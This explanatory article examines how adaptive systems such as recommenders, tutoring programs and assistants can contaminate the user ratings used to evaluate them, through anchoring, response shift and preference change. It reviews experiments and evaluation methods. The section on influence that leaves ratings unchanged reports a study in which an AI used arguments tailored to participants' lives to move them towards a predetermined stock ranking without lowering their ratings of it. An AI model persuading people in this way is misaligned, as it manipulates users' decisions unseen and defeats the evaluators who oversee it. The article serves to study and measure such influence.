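# How to evaluate systems that adapt to the people who judge them

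## Why is it hard for users to judge a system that adapts to them?

An adaptive system is software that changes its behaviour using what it has learned about the person using it. Examples include film and video recommenders, tutoring programs that choose the next exercise from a pupil's past mistakes, and conversational assistants such as ChatGPT, which now keep notes on their users from one chat to the next. Adaptation to one individual is called personalization. Months of use can change a person's taste, beliefs and idea of good service, so the system may influence the judgments used to evaluate it. This problem affects the obvious ways to find out whether the system serves people well, which are to ask them or to watch what they click on and whether they come back.

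### The adaptation loop

Netflix describes its recommender as adapting to each member in a cycle. A new member may pick a few titles she likes, which serve as her first profile. The service then records what she watches, whether she finishes it, how she rates it, and the time of day and device. The algorithms use these records, and the behaviour of members with similar tastes, to estimate how likely she is to enjoy each title, and the homepage puts the most likely ones at the top. What she chooses to watch is added to the records, where it will "supersede" the tastes she declared at the start. Netflix also uses her choices to check and improve its predictions.

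A user's response both updates the system's profile of that user and counts as a score for the system that prompted it. This is also true of answers to direct questions. YouTube, for example, says its recommender learns from satisfaction surveys, in which viewers rate videos they have watched, as well as from watch history and likes.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates the cycle. At each time *t*, the recommender scores every item for every user and shows each user the few items with the highest scores. The user either picks from that list or chooses independently among the items she knows about at time *t*, guided by her preferences at time *t*. The recommender retrains on the choices, and the next round begins. Because the user's knowledge and preferences also depend on *t*, both can change between rounds.

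An assistant's profile of a user is harder for that user to see. ChatGPT's early memory feature depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a process it calls "dreaming", which selects memories from past chats in the background. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked, and that 52% contained psychological insights about the user. OpenAI judges memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. These aims are sensible, but an assistant could meet all of them even if it had shaped the user's preferences itself.

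Users have difficulty judging an adaptive system because the system can change how they judge it. *Rater contamination* is a change of this kind, caused by the system under test. A technician can check a thermometer in melting ice because the ice melts at the same temperature however many thermometers have been in it. If the thermometer doesn't read zero, it is faulty. The test would fail if each dip warmed the bath a little towards whatever number the thermometer displayed. After enough dips the two would agree even if the thermometer was faulty, so the technician couldn't use their agreement as evidence that it was accurate.

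### What can change in the user

The standard she rates by can move. A score of 7 compares an experience with some internal idea of what a 7 is, and if that idea slips, the same service earns a higher number. Psychologists' term for such a change in the internal standard, between two answers to the same question, is *response shift*. It can also run the other way: a service that has really improved may raise its users' expectations just as fast and get a flat rating for its trouble. (A system can also push on the rating itself, for instance by displaying a predicted score next to the film.)

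A system can also change its user's beliefs, which matters most when it gives advice. If an assistant has persuaded a user of a view, she will tend to rate it as correct on that subject. It may also change what she does without changing how she rates it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports such a case. Its 240 participants ranked three anonymized pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and then ranked them again. For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their demographic details and values, while the recommendation and evidence stayed the same. The tailored framing raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. The study detected no difference between the two groups on seven measures of the AI itself, including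 perceived correctness and trust.

The three stocks were comparably good investments, so nobody who changed their ranking made a mistake, and a sample of 240 can miss small effects on ratings. Participants did report feeling more influenced, but their ratings of the AI alone would not have shown the 24-percentage-point increase in how many people changed their minds. It is also unclear what changed in these people, since a new ranking could reflect a new belief about a company's prospects or a new willingness to accept risk.

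A user who becomes more willing to accept risk has changed her preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking something. In their account, preference and behaviour cause each other, because people do what they like and also come to like what they have been doing. A recommender that steers behaviour can therefore cause a *preference shift*, a change in what the user wants or values. Her later judgment of the system may be sincere and accurately reflect what she now prefers, even though she would have judged it differently before. Which of the two judgments should count is a moral question that better measurement will not answer.

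Finally, a system can change its users' skills, which Franklin and colleagues call capability and tie to changes in performance. A tutoring program is meant to improve skill, and the learner's approval is at best weak evidence that it has. People on average prefer activities they find easy, so a tutor might be popular because its exercises feel effortless, even if learners gain little skill. Skill also affects how well users can judge the system. Someone who has let an assistant write all her letters for a year may be less able to spot a bad one.

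### The basic tools of evaluation

*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example of how observing users can mislead. People who see more error messages and crashes in Microsoft's Office 365 are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users run into more crashes and also tend to stay. A *randomized comparison* avoids this problem by assigning each user a version at random, so that the groups differ systematically only in the version they receive. An *A/B test* is a randomized comparison of two versions of a live product. The estimated effect is the average outcome in group B minus the average outcome in group A.

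If users are randomly assigned to versions of an adaptive system and those using version B give higher ratings, randomization rules out the explanation that B happened to attract more contented people. But B may have raised the ratings either by serving its users better or by lowering their standards. Randomization can't distinguish between these explanations because B is the cause in both cases.

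Testers often compare systems on a *proxy measure*, something quick to record that stands in for a goal too slow or too vague to measure directly. A proxy can improve while the system gets worse. Kohavi and Longbotham warn that a search engine's market share can rise for a while when its results get worse, because people have to type more queries to find an answer. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that Netflix uses viewing time as a proxy for retention, the share of members who keep their subscription. Retention changes so little that detecting a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can take about two million members in each group. Retention is itself a proxy for the value members get from the service, on the reasoning that anyone can cancel at any time. That reasoning is partly right, but a member whose taste has drifted towards whatever the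 service offers will also watch more and stay longer.

*Offline evaluation* tests a system on recorded data instead of live users. Netflix engineers, for example, might train many variants of an algorithm on records that end two days ago, have each variant rank the catalogue, and check how high it placed the videos that members watched in those two days. The method is inexpensive and repeatable. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Zangerle and Bauer in which more than 70% of published recommender studies rely on it. Its "major drawback", according to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, is the assumption that members would have behaved the same way if the new algorithm had made the suggestions. The records are also sparse and uneven, as *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*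 (2026) stresses, because any one user has responded to only a small fraction of the catalogue. The people in the records had also already spent months or years using the old recommender.

An *external criterion* is a measure of success that does not depend on the user's opinion of the system. The melting ice is one, and an exam can be one for a tutoring program. An external criterion for a film recommender is much less obvious, because the user's enjoyment is most of what anyone wants from it.

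### One rating, four histories

In a hypothetical case, Ruth joins a film service in January and after two weeks rates its recommendations 6 out of 10. In June she rates them 8.

Perhaps the recommendations got better. In January the homepage kept offering Ruth heist films, which bore her, and by June the system had replaced them with the slow family dramas she loves. In that case, Ruth hasn't changed, and the two-point increase reflects an improvement in the service.

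The recommendations may also be as mediocre as before, while her standards have dropped. She used to compare the service with a friend who ran a video shop and rarely suggested a film she disliked. After five months without his advice, she compares the service with its homepage from last week, and she has become more generous to films of every sort.

She may instead have come to like heist films. The homepage offered so many that she watched a dozen, learned their conventions, and now looks forward to the next one. In that case the list has not changed since January, and it deserves an 8 by her present taste, though by her old taste it would still be a 6.

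Or she may have got used to the service. She knows which rows to skip, and the layout no longer irritates her. If so, a service with the same homepage for everyone would have gained the same two points. This is an *exposure effect*, a change in ratings or behaviour that comes from repeated use, whether or not the system is personalized.

We can't tell these histories apart from the 6 and the 8 alone, and averaging over a million members would not help. More measurements might help. Suppose Ruth rated a saved copy of the January homepage again in June, in the app as she now knows it. Suppose she also scored the same set of films from all genres in both months, and the service never offered her any of them in between.

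| What happened | June rating of the January homepage | June scores for the old batch of films |
|---|---|---|
| Better recommendations | 6 | As in January |
| Lower standards | 8 | Higher in every genre |
| Changed taste | 8 | Higher for heist films only |
| Familiarity | 8 | As in January |

Real users will not fit these categories so neatly. Ruth may have become both fonder of heist films and less demanding, or she may remember her January answers and repeat them to be consistent. Still, the table shows what kind of evidence is missing when we know only that a rating rose.

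### The personalization paradox

The system has a version of the evaluator's problem, because it infers what the user is like from behaviour that it has influenced. *The Personalization Paradox* (Ontañón and Zhu, 2021), which takes its title from a phrase by the writer Jarno Koponen, traces the paradox to a conflict between two parts of every personalized system, user modelling and adaptation. User modelling tries to find out what the person is like, but adaptation changes her surroundings and therefore the behaviour that the model is supposed to describe.

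The conflict can produce a self-reinforcing loop. In one hypothetical example, Netflix wrongly concludes that a viewer likes only science fiction and recommends nothing else. She can choose only from what is offered, so she watches science fiction, and her viewing data then seems to confirm the error. The conflict can also change what the user wants. In a second version of the example, the profile is accurate, and the viewer does prefer science fiction when given a broad mix of genres. But after the system fills her homepage with science fiction, she starts to want documentaries, which makes the profile wrong.

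*Personalization Paradox in Behavior Change Apps* (Zhu, Dallal and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with a fitness app. Each day, the app displayed the step counts of four other people, all of them artificial, and let the user pick one person to read about. The aim was to learn whether each user did better by comparing herself with more active or less active people. For nine days, everyone saw a random assortment. For the next twelve, an algorithm chose the assortment for the experimental group, while the control group still saw random ones. In the first nine days, individual participants' choices showed no consistency. In the next twelve, stable differences between people accounted for 36% of the variation in choices in the experimental group and 9% in the control group.

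Zhu and colleagues are cautious about reading this as the system discovering what its users are like, because the algorithm had narrowed the options. A user who sees only people more active than herself will pick someone more active every time. The algorithm's choices also didn't match the preferences participants had reported in a questionnaire beforehand, and if anything ran opposite to them. The percentages deserve little weight because the data came from just 48 people, mostly young and all recruited through one university, but narrowing the options can shape users' choices whatever the exact percentages are.

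The remedies have drawbacks. The researchers left out competition and step goals to avoid pushing users towards one kind of comparison, and they concede that this may have made the app less effective at getting people to walk. Ontañón and Zhu propose measuring people in a neutral setting first and adapting afterwards, though nobody knows whether preferences measured in the neutral setting still hold once the system adapts. Another option is to update the profile faster. In the simulations of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), assistants that kept following their users' past preferences left the population worse off. Faster updating may offset some of that harm, but it also means the system will quickly follow changes that it caused itself.

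### What users know that nobody else does

Users' verdicts still have value. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) notes that the same answer from an assistant can satisfy one person and disappoint another, depending on what each expects and has asked for before. In a test reported in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants compared pairs of replies in random order and preferred the personalized one 62% of the time, often because it suited the moment or left them the amount of control they wanted. Data from a large population had revealed the dimensions along which people differ but could not fully determine what a given person wanted on each, so the system still had to learn that from the person.

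Users' knowledge has gaps. One of the two Netflix authors looked at the top nine videos that two versions of the ranking algorithm had picked for him and had no idea which set was better. But he was judging the videos before watching them, and he might still have been able to say, after watching one, whether he had enjoyed it.

Evaluators also cannot avoid the problem by relying on what people do instead of what they say. Franklin and colleagues note that stated preferences depend on honesty and on the wording of the question, while preferences inferred from behaviour depend on assumptions about how rationally people choose. They cite a 2018 formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observing a person's behaviour cannot reveal both what she wants and how rational she is unless the observer adds assumptions about what is good for her. If Ruth watches four heist films in a weekend, the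 log is consistent with her loving heist films and with her being too tired to look for anything else. Ruth has evidence about which is true that the log does not contain, though she may still be wrong.

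## How does a system change the ratings its users give?

A number shown on screen can change the rating a user gives, and this is the easiest form of rater contamination to study. An experimenter shows someone a false prediction of how much they will like a film, asks for their own rating, and checks whether it has moved towards the prediction. Psychologists call this shift towards a previously seen number *anchoring*. Changes in a user's standards are harder to study because they may take months and there is no record of what the standards used to be.

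### Anchoring

*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley et al., 2003) reports three experiments on MovieLens, a film recommendation site built for research at the University of Minnesota. In one, users re-rated films while the site displayed predictions that sometimes differed from their earlier ratings. *Explanations and Interface Variations* (Sami, 2009) reports that users repeated their earlier rating about 60% of the time, and more often when the displayed prediction was accurate. False predictions shifted ratings toward the predicted value. *Good ratings gone bad* (Innovations Report) describes some users switching from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse.

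In another experiment, users rated films for the first time. Some saw predictions that the researchers had skewed up or down, while a control group saw the real ones. Users in all groups tended to rate towards the prediction they saw. In the remaining experiment, users rated fairly consistently across different rating scales, although they gave higher ratings when they could choose only between like and dislike.

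Users noticed that something was wrong when the site's predictions were inaccurate, and they expressed dissatisfaction with the site. But their film ratings still leaned towards the false predictions. An evaluator who had only the film ratings would have overestimated how well the site predicted taste.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ran a laboratory experiment in which participants watched television programmes and rated them immediately afterwards. Even with the programme fresh in mind, participants gave ratings that leaned towards the one the recommender had displayed. The effect grew in proportion to the distortion in the displayed rating. It also depended on how reliable participants thought the recommender was, so simply seeing a number beforehand doesn't fully explain it. People seem to have treated the prediction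 partly as evidence, which is reasonable for someone who can't decide whether a comedy deserves a 3 or a 4, but it means the rating is no longer an independent check on the prediction.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, tried to remove the effect by changing the display. Participants rated some jokes, and a recommender predicted how they would rate others. The researchers displayed some predictions unchanged, some raised by one star and some lowered by one star. They calculated each joke's *rating drift*, the participant's rating minus the recommender's original prediction. On control jokes, which showed no prediction, average predicted and actual ratings differed by only 0.005 stars, so a general tendency to predict too high or too low could not explain the drift on the other jokes.

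Ratings drifted toward the prediction with all seven displays, which included exact numbers, vaguer numbers, graphics, stars and a binary verdict. When the display showed an exact number, ratings were 0.80 stars higher after a raised prediction than after a lowered one. The binary display had the smallest gap, 0.45 stars. The raised and lowered predictions were two stars apart, so participants' ratings moved by 22% to 40% of that distance. A second study also varied how participants entered their ratings. The gap was 0.70 to 0.79 stars when the prediction and the answer used the same format, numeric or graphic, and 0.49 to 0.55 stars when the formats differed. Mixing formats is an easy way to reduce the bias, but more than half of it remains.

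Anchoring also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose it predicts 4 stars for a film that a viewer would otherwise rate 3, an error of one star. If she sees the prediction first and moves a third of the way towards it, she submits 3.33, and the recorded error falls to 0.67 although the prediction is just as bad. The system then uses her rating to make its next predictions for her and for people with similar tastes, which is why Sami describes such manipulation as somewhat self-sustaining.

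Hiding the prediction until the user has given her rating would remove this anchor, but it would not help if months of use had changed what she means by three stars.

### Response shift and the then-test

Researchers in education encountered the problem of changing standards in the 1970s. Howard and colleagues studied a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as *more* dogmatic after the course than before, yet in interviews they described it as beneficial. In 1979, Howard and colleagues attributed this to a change in the participants' internal standard. Presumably the participants had learned to recognize dogmatism and were judging themselves more strictly. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term "response shift" to this 1979 explanation.

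Health researchers, among them Sprangers and Schwartz, have since separated three forms of response shift. *Recalibration* is a change in the internal standard itself.

*Reprioritization* is a change in how much each part of a judgment matters. Ruth, the hypothetical film-service member whose rating rose from 6 to 8, might rate the films on her homepage 5 and the ease of finding one 9 in both January and June. Her overall rating would be 6 if the films counted for three-quarters of it in January, and 8 if they counted for only a quarter in June. Neither the service nor her opinion of any part of it would have changed. An evaluator could see this by asking her to rate the parts separately, but not from her overall rating alone.

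*Reconceptualization* is a change in what the question means to the person answering. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self-reported psychopathology* gives the example of patients who, before treatment, had never thought of bodily symptoms as part of depression. Ruth might at first take "a good recommendation" to mean a film she would never have found alone, and later take it to mean anything she is willing to finish.

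Howard and colleagues proposed the *then-test* to correct for recalibration. After the course, participants rate themselves as they are now and, immediately afterwards, as they were before it. Because they give both ratings at about the same time, they presumably use the same standard, and the difference should show how much they have really changed.

Suppose a participant rates her dogmatism at 4 out of 10 before the course and 5 after it. On these figures, the course made her a point worse. But when she looks back afterwards, she rates her earlier self at 7. By her present standard she has improved by two points, from 7 to 5, while her standard has shifted by three, from 4 to 7. The calculation rests on an identity:

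*after − before = (after − then) + (then − before)*

Here the equation becomes 1 = −2 + 3. The first bracket is the estimate of real change and the second is the estimate of response shift. In Ruth's case, *before* is 6 and *after* is 8. If she rates the January recommendations at 6 in June, the whole rise counts as improvement. If she rates them at 8, none of it does, though this would not prove that her standards had fallen, because her taste may have changed instead.

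Defenders of the method can point out that some people can't give a good first answer. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* explains that its questionnaire asks patients to rate their earlier state in retrospect because early participants had made remarks such as "I never knew that I could feel like this". Someone who doesn't know that a state is possible can't allow for it when she rates herself. The same might be true of a person rating her first week with an assistant, before she knows what a good one can do.

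The main objection to the then-test is that it relies on memory. The gap between the original answer and the retrospective one combines any response shift with any error of recall, and the gap alone can't show how much comes from each. Suppose Ruth's standards have fallen so far that she would give the January homepage an 8 if she saw it again, but she remembers only its worst films and rates it 7. The then-test would show a one-point improvement that never happened. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* states this objection in its title.

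*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee ligament surgery, acknowledges that no valid method exists for separating the two components. It ignored discrepancies smaller than a tenth of the scale, which should filter out small random errors but not a large, consistent tendency to remember the past as worse than it was. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* reports an attempt to correct the then-test for recall bias in older hospital patients, and concludes that this bias probably affects their retrospective answers.

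Interviews suggest that patients' standards do change, though not all in the same direction. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of interview research, describes a study in which 14 of 65 patients showed evidence of response shift. Eleven said that some of their then-test answers gave a better picture of their initial symptoms than their original answers had, and six said that some gave a worse one (three patients said both). Opposite shifts like these can cancel out in an average. In another study, cancer patients changed the comparison behind their answer between the two occasions in 152 of 342 cases (44%). In most of the first answers, patients compared their present state with life before the diagnosis.

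Statistical methods avoid the retrospective question but need more data. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes one that requires at least three measurements per person. The analyst uses a model to predict each self-rating, then tracks the gap between the prediction and the actual rating. If the gap changes systematically over time, people may be answering by a different standard. To use this method on a recommender, the analyst would need predictors that the recommender had not influenced, which would exclude viewing time, for example.

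Showing Ruth a saved copy of the January homepage would avoid errors of recall. Doctors can't do the same, because they can't return a patient to her January condition. But by June, Ruth may have seen half the films on the page.

These methods come from classrooms and clinics, where illness, recovery and deliberate teaching can shift people's standards. They show that the shift can be large enough to mislead an evaluator, but they don't show how much a film service or an assistant would change people's standards.

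### Ratings before and after trying an item

A shorter comparison is between what a user expects from an item and what she thinks of it after trying it. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, used this comparison to test explanations, the short texts that accompany recommended items ("this film stars your favourite actor"). A good explanation helps people choose well rather than merely persuading them to try or buy the item. Asking users whether an explanation was helpful may reveal only whether they liked the explanation.

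Tintarev and Masthoff therefore adopted a measure that Bilgic and Mooney proposed in 2005. The user reads the explanation and rates how much she expects to like the item, then tries the item and rates it again. The evaluator subtracts the second rating from the first. If the user rates the item 6 before trying it and 3 after, the result is +3, and the explanation oversold the item. If she rates it 3 before and 6 after, the result is −3, and the explanation undersold it. These two errors would average to zero, so the evaluator also needs the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs.

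Four small experiments, with between 33 and 48 participants each, used this measure on seven-point scales. The researchers picked items at random instead of with a real recommender, so that the quality of the recommendations would not affect the result. Some participants read explanations that described an item's features without regard to their tastes. Others read personalized explanations built around the features they had said mattered to them. In the first three experiments, participants read Amazon reviews of the item instead of trying it. In the last, they watched short films.

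| Experiment | Average error, not personalized | Average error, personalized | Liking for explanation, not personalized | Liking for explanation, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first test | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, second test | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films, watched | 1.78 | 1.69 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

In the first three experiments, people liked the personalized explanations more but predicted their own later ratings less accurately after reading them. The difference in error was statistically significant only for cameras. For cameras, personalization also made people more willing to form an opinion. Only 1.6% of those who read the personalized version declined to give a first rating, compared with 16.7% of those who read the non-personalized version.

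The explanations in the camera experiment did not oversell the cameras, however. People in every group liked the cameras more after reading the reviews than they had expected to. That may be because the reviews were so favourable, with 326 good ratings and 25 bad ones. When participants watched real films, the pattern disappeared, and neither difference between the two kinds of explanation was significant. The personalized explanations in that experiment often named directors or voice actors whom nobody recognized, which may be why people no longer preferred them. The experiments give fair evidence that people's approval of an explanation is a poor guide to its usefulness, and much weaker evidence that personalization makes explanations worse.

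An explanation can also score well on this measure because it is uninformative. Someone who has no idea what to expect may choose 4, the middle of the scale, and then her error can't exceed 3. In the short-film experiment, the average error was smallest, at 1.09, when the explanation gave only whether the film was in a top-50 list. But 28.9% of the first ratings in that group were missing because people declined to give them. Tintarev and Masthoff advise reporting refusals and the spread of ratings alongside the error.

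The anchoring experiments suggest that a prediction can shift the rating someone gives straight after watching a programme, and a glowing explanation might do the same. Suppose a viewer would rate a film 3 without reading about it. After a sober explanation, she expects a 4 but still rates it 3. A glowing explanation leads her to expect a 6, and she rates the film 5, either because she enjoyed it more or because she doesn't want to contradict herself. Both expectations are one point above her eventual rating, so the measure treats the explanations as equally good. Comparing ratings with those of a control group that watched the film without any explanation would reveal the inflation.

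### Influence that leaves ratings unchanged

In a stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, personalized arguments changed people's decisions but did not detectably change their ratings of the AI. The experiment tested two kinds of personalization. One adapted the AI's tone to the participant's personality. The other tied its arguments to facts about the participant's life, such as occupation, age, household and values. A person who valued security might read that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". There were four groups of sixty people, who received both kinds, only the first, only the second, or neither. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed the same six stages of argument with everyone. Two other AI models checked the transcripts and found its coverage of the evidence equivalent with and without personalization.

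The arguments were persuasive even without personalization, as 26.7% of people who received neither kind changed their ranking. Matching the AI's tone to the participant had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests, but tying the arguments to the participant's life raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%.

The two groups' ratings of the AI barely differed. On seven-point scales, people who received arguments about their own lives rated the quality of its responses at 5.86, and the others rated it at 5.92. For the correctness of its ranking, the scores were 5.42 and 5.38. The other five ratings covered likeability, intelligence, two kinds of trust and willingness to return. Thumbs-up data from such conversations would probably have been similar for both groups.

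Rahman and colleagues ran equivalence tests to check whether the data could rule out differences larger than 0.4 standard deviations. The data ruled them out for six of the seven ratings. The exception was likeability, which was if anything slightly lower among people who received the personalized arguments. The researchers chose the limit after collecting the data, and the tests did not rule out smaller differences. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations could matter to a company comparing two versions of a product.

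The evidence of influence is also mixed, because personalization changed the order in which participants ranked the stocks but had no detectable effect on how much more willing they were to buy the AI's favourite. Participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company on a scale from 0 to 100. After the conversation, they had moved towards the AI's first choice and away from its last by 27.6 points with personalized arguments and 27.4 without. It is therefore hard to know how deeply they changed their minds.

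Agreement with the AI was a poor guide to its influence in another way. Participants whose first rankings were further from the AI's tended to move more towards it (a correlation of 0.40), partly because they had further to go, but they also tended to judge its ranking less correct (a correlation of −0.23).

MovieLens users could compare a false prediction with their own experience of a film, and they grew dissatisfied with the site. The investors could not check the AI's arguments this way, because all three stocks were reasonable choices. When those arguments were about their own lives, though, their average agreement with statements that the AI had influenced their decision rose from 4.46 to 5.20 out of 7. An evaluator could therefore learn more by asking users directly about influence, and even more by recording their decisions before and after the conversation. Rahman and colleagues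 recommend reporting these decisions alongside ratings.

These results come from a single session of at most ten minutes, with one task and imaginary money. The participants were American adults who had already invested in shares. They re-ranked the stocks as soon as the conversation ended, so nobody knows whether the new rankings would have lasted until the next day. With more experience of the AI, people might learn to resist such arguments. They might also come to trust it more because of its tone, which had no reliable effect in ten minutes.

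## How can the effect of personalization be separated from the effect of use?

Rahman and colleagues could measure the effect of tailoring arguments because some of their investors heard the same arguments untailored. Evaluators of adaptive systems have long used this method. One group uses the system as designed, another uses it with the adaptation switched off, and the difference between them is the estimated effect of personalization. Both groups get used to the layout and to taking advice from a machine, so the effect of exposure should cancel out. In 1990 Totterdell and Boyle raised three objections that still apply: it is unclear which fixed version is a fair control, it is unclear when to compare the groups, and the result can't show that different users need different settings.

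### Which fixed version?

A system with its adaptation switched off may not be something a company would ship. A film service without its recommender might be an alphabetical list of ten thousand titles, and doing better than that list proves little. So the evaluator has to design a version that doesn't adapt for comparison, and her choice can decide the result. The table gives invented figures for a tutoring program that can set easy, medium or hard exercises and has equal numbers of beginners and advanced pupils.

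| Exercises | Beginners' gain in test score | Advanced pupils' gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always easy | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Always medium | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Always hard | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Adapted to the pupil | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Adaptation adds three points compared with the always-easy version and two compared with the always-medium one. Two is the fairer estimate, because giving everyone the medium version would gain the other point without adaptation.

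These figures also show that the two kinds of pupil need different exercises, but comparing results with and without personalization would not reveal that. Suppose instead that every pupil learned most from hard exercises. A program that gradually moved everybody on to them would beat an always-easy version, and its makers might credit personalization with a gain they could have achieved by making hard exercises the default. To rule this out, the evaluator has to try each setting on each kind of pupil. With ten settings and ten kinds of pupil, that requires a hundred groups.

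Timing complicates the comparison because users learn how to use a system while it adapts to them. On the first day, the adaptive version has almost no information about the user. After some months, users of the fixed version may have learned to work around its faults. Either version could do better depending on when the evaluator compares them, which is one reason short and long tests can give different results.

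### Testing one layer at a time

When an adaptive version loses such a comparison, the result doesn't show what went wrong. *Layered evaluation*, which researchers were advocating by 2001, splits adaptation into steps and tests each one separately.

The evaluator of Ruth's film service starts with the input data. If Ruth's nephew watches cartoons on her account, the log accurately records what the account played but not what Ruth watched, and a week's viewing diary would expose the error. Next, the evaluator checks the inferences by comparing the profile with evidence from outside the system, such as what Ruth picks from a broad list that nobody has tailored to her. (For a tutoring program, a short test of the skill would do.) The evaluator then checks the adaptation decisions by giving the system a profile known to be correct and looking at what it recommends. A service could correctly infer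 that Ruth loves slow family dramas and still fill her homepage with fifteen by the same director. The evaluator tests the whole interaction last, with Ruth using the service as she normally would.

Asking users whether their profile is right can be an unreliable way to test a system's inferences. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), 23 middle-school pupils each chose between their true learner profile and its opposite after a reading session. Fourteen chose the true one, which is close to what guessing would produce. In the experimental group, 9 of 12 chose correctly, compared with 5 of 11 in the control group. The researchers suggest that the personalized paragraphs may have influenced the choice. The difference is weak evidence, but if they are right, personalization made pupils more likely to agree with the profile it was based on.

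Brusilovsky and Eklund, in *A Study of User Model Based Link Annotation in Educational Hypermedia*, tested InterBook, an electronic textbook that estimated what each student knew and put a coloured bullet beside each link: green for a recommended page, red for one the student wasn't ready for, and white for one with nothing new. Twenty-five trainee teachers used it to study databases and then spreadsheets. About half saw the bullets only in the first chapter, and the rest only in the second. The students also took multiple-choice tests, which served as an external measure.

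On the database test, students with the bullets averaged 6.41 and those without averaged 7.12. On the spreadsheet test, those with the bullets averaged 8.10 and those without averaged 7.77. Brusilovsky and Eklund call the first difference a statistically significant harm, but their *t* value of −0.37 is far too small to be significant with 25 students, so either the value or the conclusion must be wrong. The same group of students scored higher on both tests, although it had the bullets for only one of them. Averaged across the two tests, students scored 0.19 points lower with the bullets, which is best read as no detectable effect.

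A later layered re-analysis concluded that InterBook estimated what students knew accurately but gave them poor advice. The original logs suggest another explanation. Students made about 80% of their moves with the Continue and Back buttons, which carried no bullets, so the advice could not help or harm them most of the time. Among students who had the bullets for the database chapter, those who followed them more closely also scored higher (a correlation of 0.67), which is evidence against the view that the advice was bad. For the group without bullets, the researchers worked out which links would have had green bullets and found that students who happened to choose them did slightly worse, if anything (−0.38). The advice may have helped those who took it, or students who follow advice may also study harder. With a dozen students in each group, there is too little data to tell which.

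### The DeepMind trial

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a much larger comparison at Google DeepMind. They pre-registered it, putting their main questions and planned analysis on record in advance. Participants talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on five consecutive days, about their relationships with other people. Of the 1,107 who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

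Everyone first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, values, recent life events and hobbies. The researchers then randomly assigned people to three arms. In the control arm, the chatbot started afresh every day. In the memory arm, it received a running summary of the participant's earlier conversations. From the first day, the chatbot in the survey arm received a summary of the participant's questionnaire answers. Participants noticed the personalization. On a seven-point scale, they rated the memory chatbot 0.80 points more personalized than the control, and the survey chatbot 0.94 points more.

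After each session, participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot, and rated its competence and usefulness. All three measures rose over the week. The table shows the rise from the first session to the fifth for the two measures with published slopes for every arm. (Each figure is the slope per session multiplied by four.)

| Rise over five sessions | Control | Memory | Survey |
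|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Usefulness | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

In DeepMind's study, closeness rose by 0.72 points in five days among people whose chatbot remembered them, and by 0.60 among people whose chatbot forgot them every night. The difference of 0.12 is well within the range of chance, with a margin of error from roughly −0.1 to 0.4. Memory may therefore add something to closeness. But if DeepMind had run only the memory arm, the rise would still have been statistically solid, and a before-and-after comparison would have attributed all of it to memory, about six times the best estimate of memory's effect. Competence also rose, by 0.14 points per session in the control arm, and the other arms did not detectably differ.

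Akbulut and colleagues attribute these rises to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the trial had no arm in which people went without a chatbot for the week, so the conclusion rests on a before-and-after comparison. The topics also changed. The first was the participant's ideal of a healthy relationship, and the fifth was planning a difficult conversation they needed to have, which might well feel more intimate with any listener. The same caution applies to a more worrying result. In the control and memory arms, people ended the study less comfortable about asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Five days with a chatbot may have caused this, or people may answer such a question differently the second time.

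Some outcomes differed by arm. People in the survey arm finished the study more comfortable than the control group about consulting a human expert, and this difference remained significant after correction for the number of pre-registered tests. The other differences come from exploratory tests without that correction, so one or two may be due to chance. In the memory arm, the number of personal details people disclosed grew faster from session to session than in the control arm, although they didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate. When the chatbot suggested uses for a paperclip, people in the memory arm accepted about half a suggestion more than the control group out of ten workable ones, but no more of the impossible ones. Both personalized arms ended the week less convinced than the control group that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots.

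The largest of these differences was in people's willingness to act on the chatbot's advice. After the first session, it was lower in the personalized arms, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale in the memory arm and 0.39 in the survey arm. By the fifth session, the fitted gaps had shrunk to about 0.26 and 0.19. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people resist a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built rapport with it.

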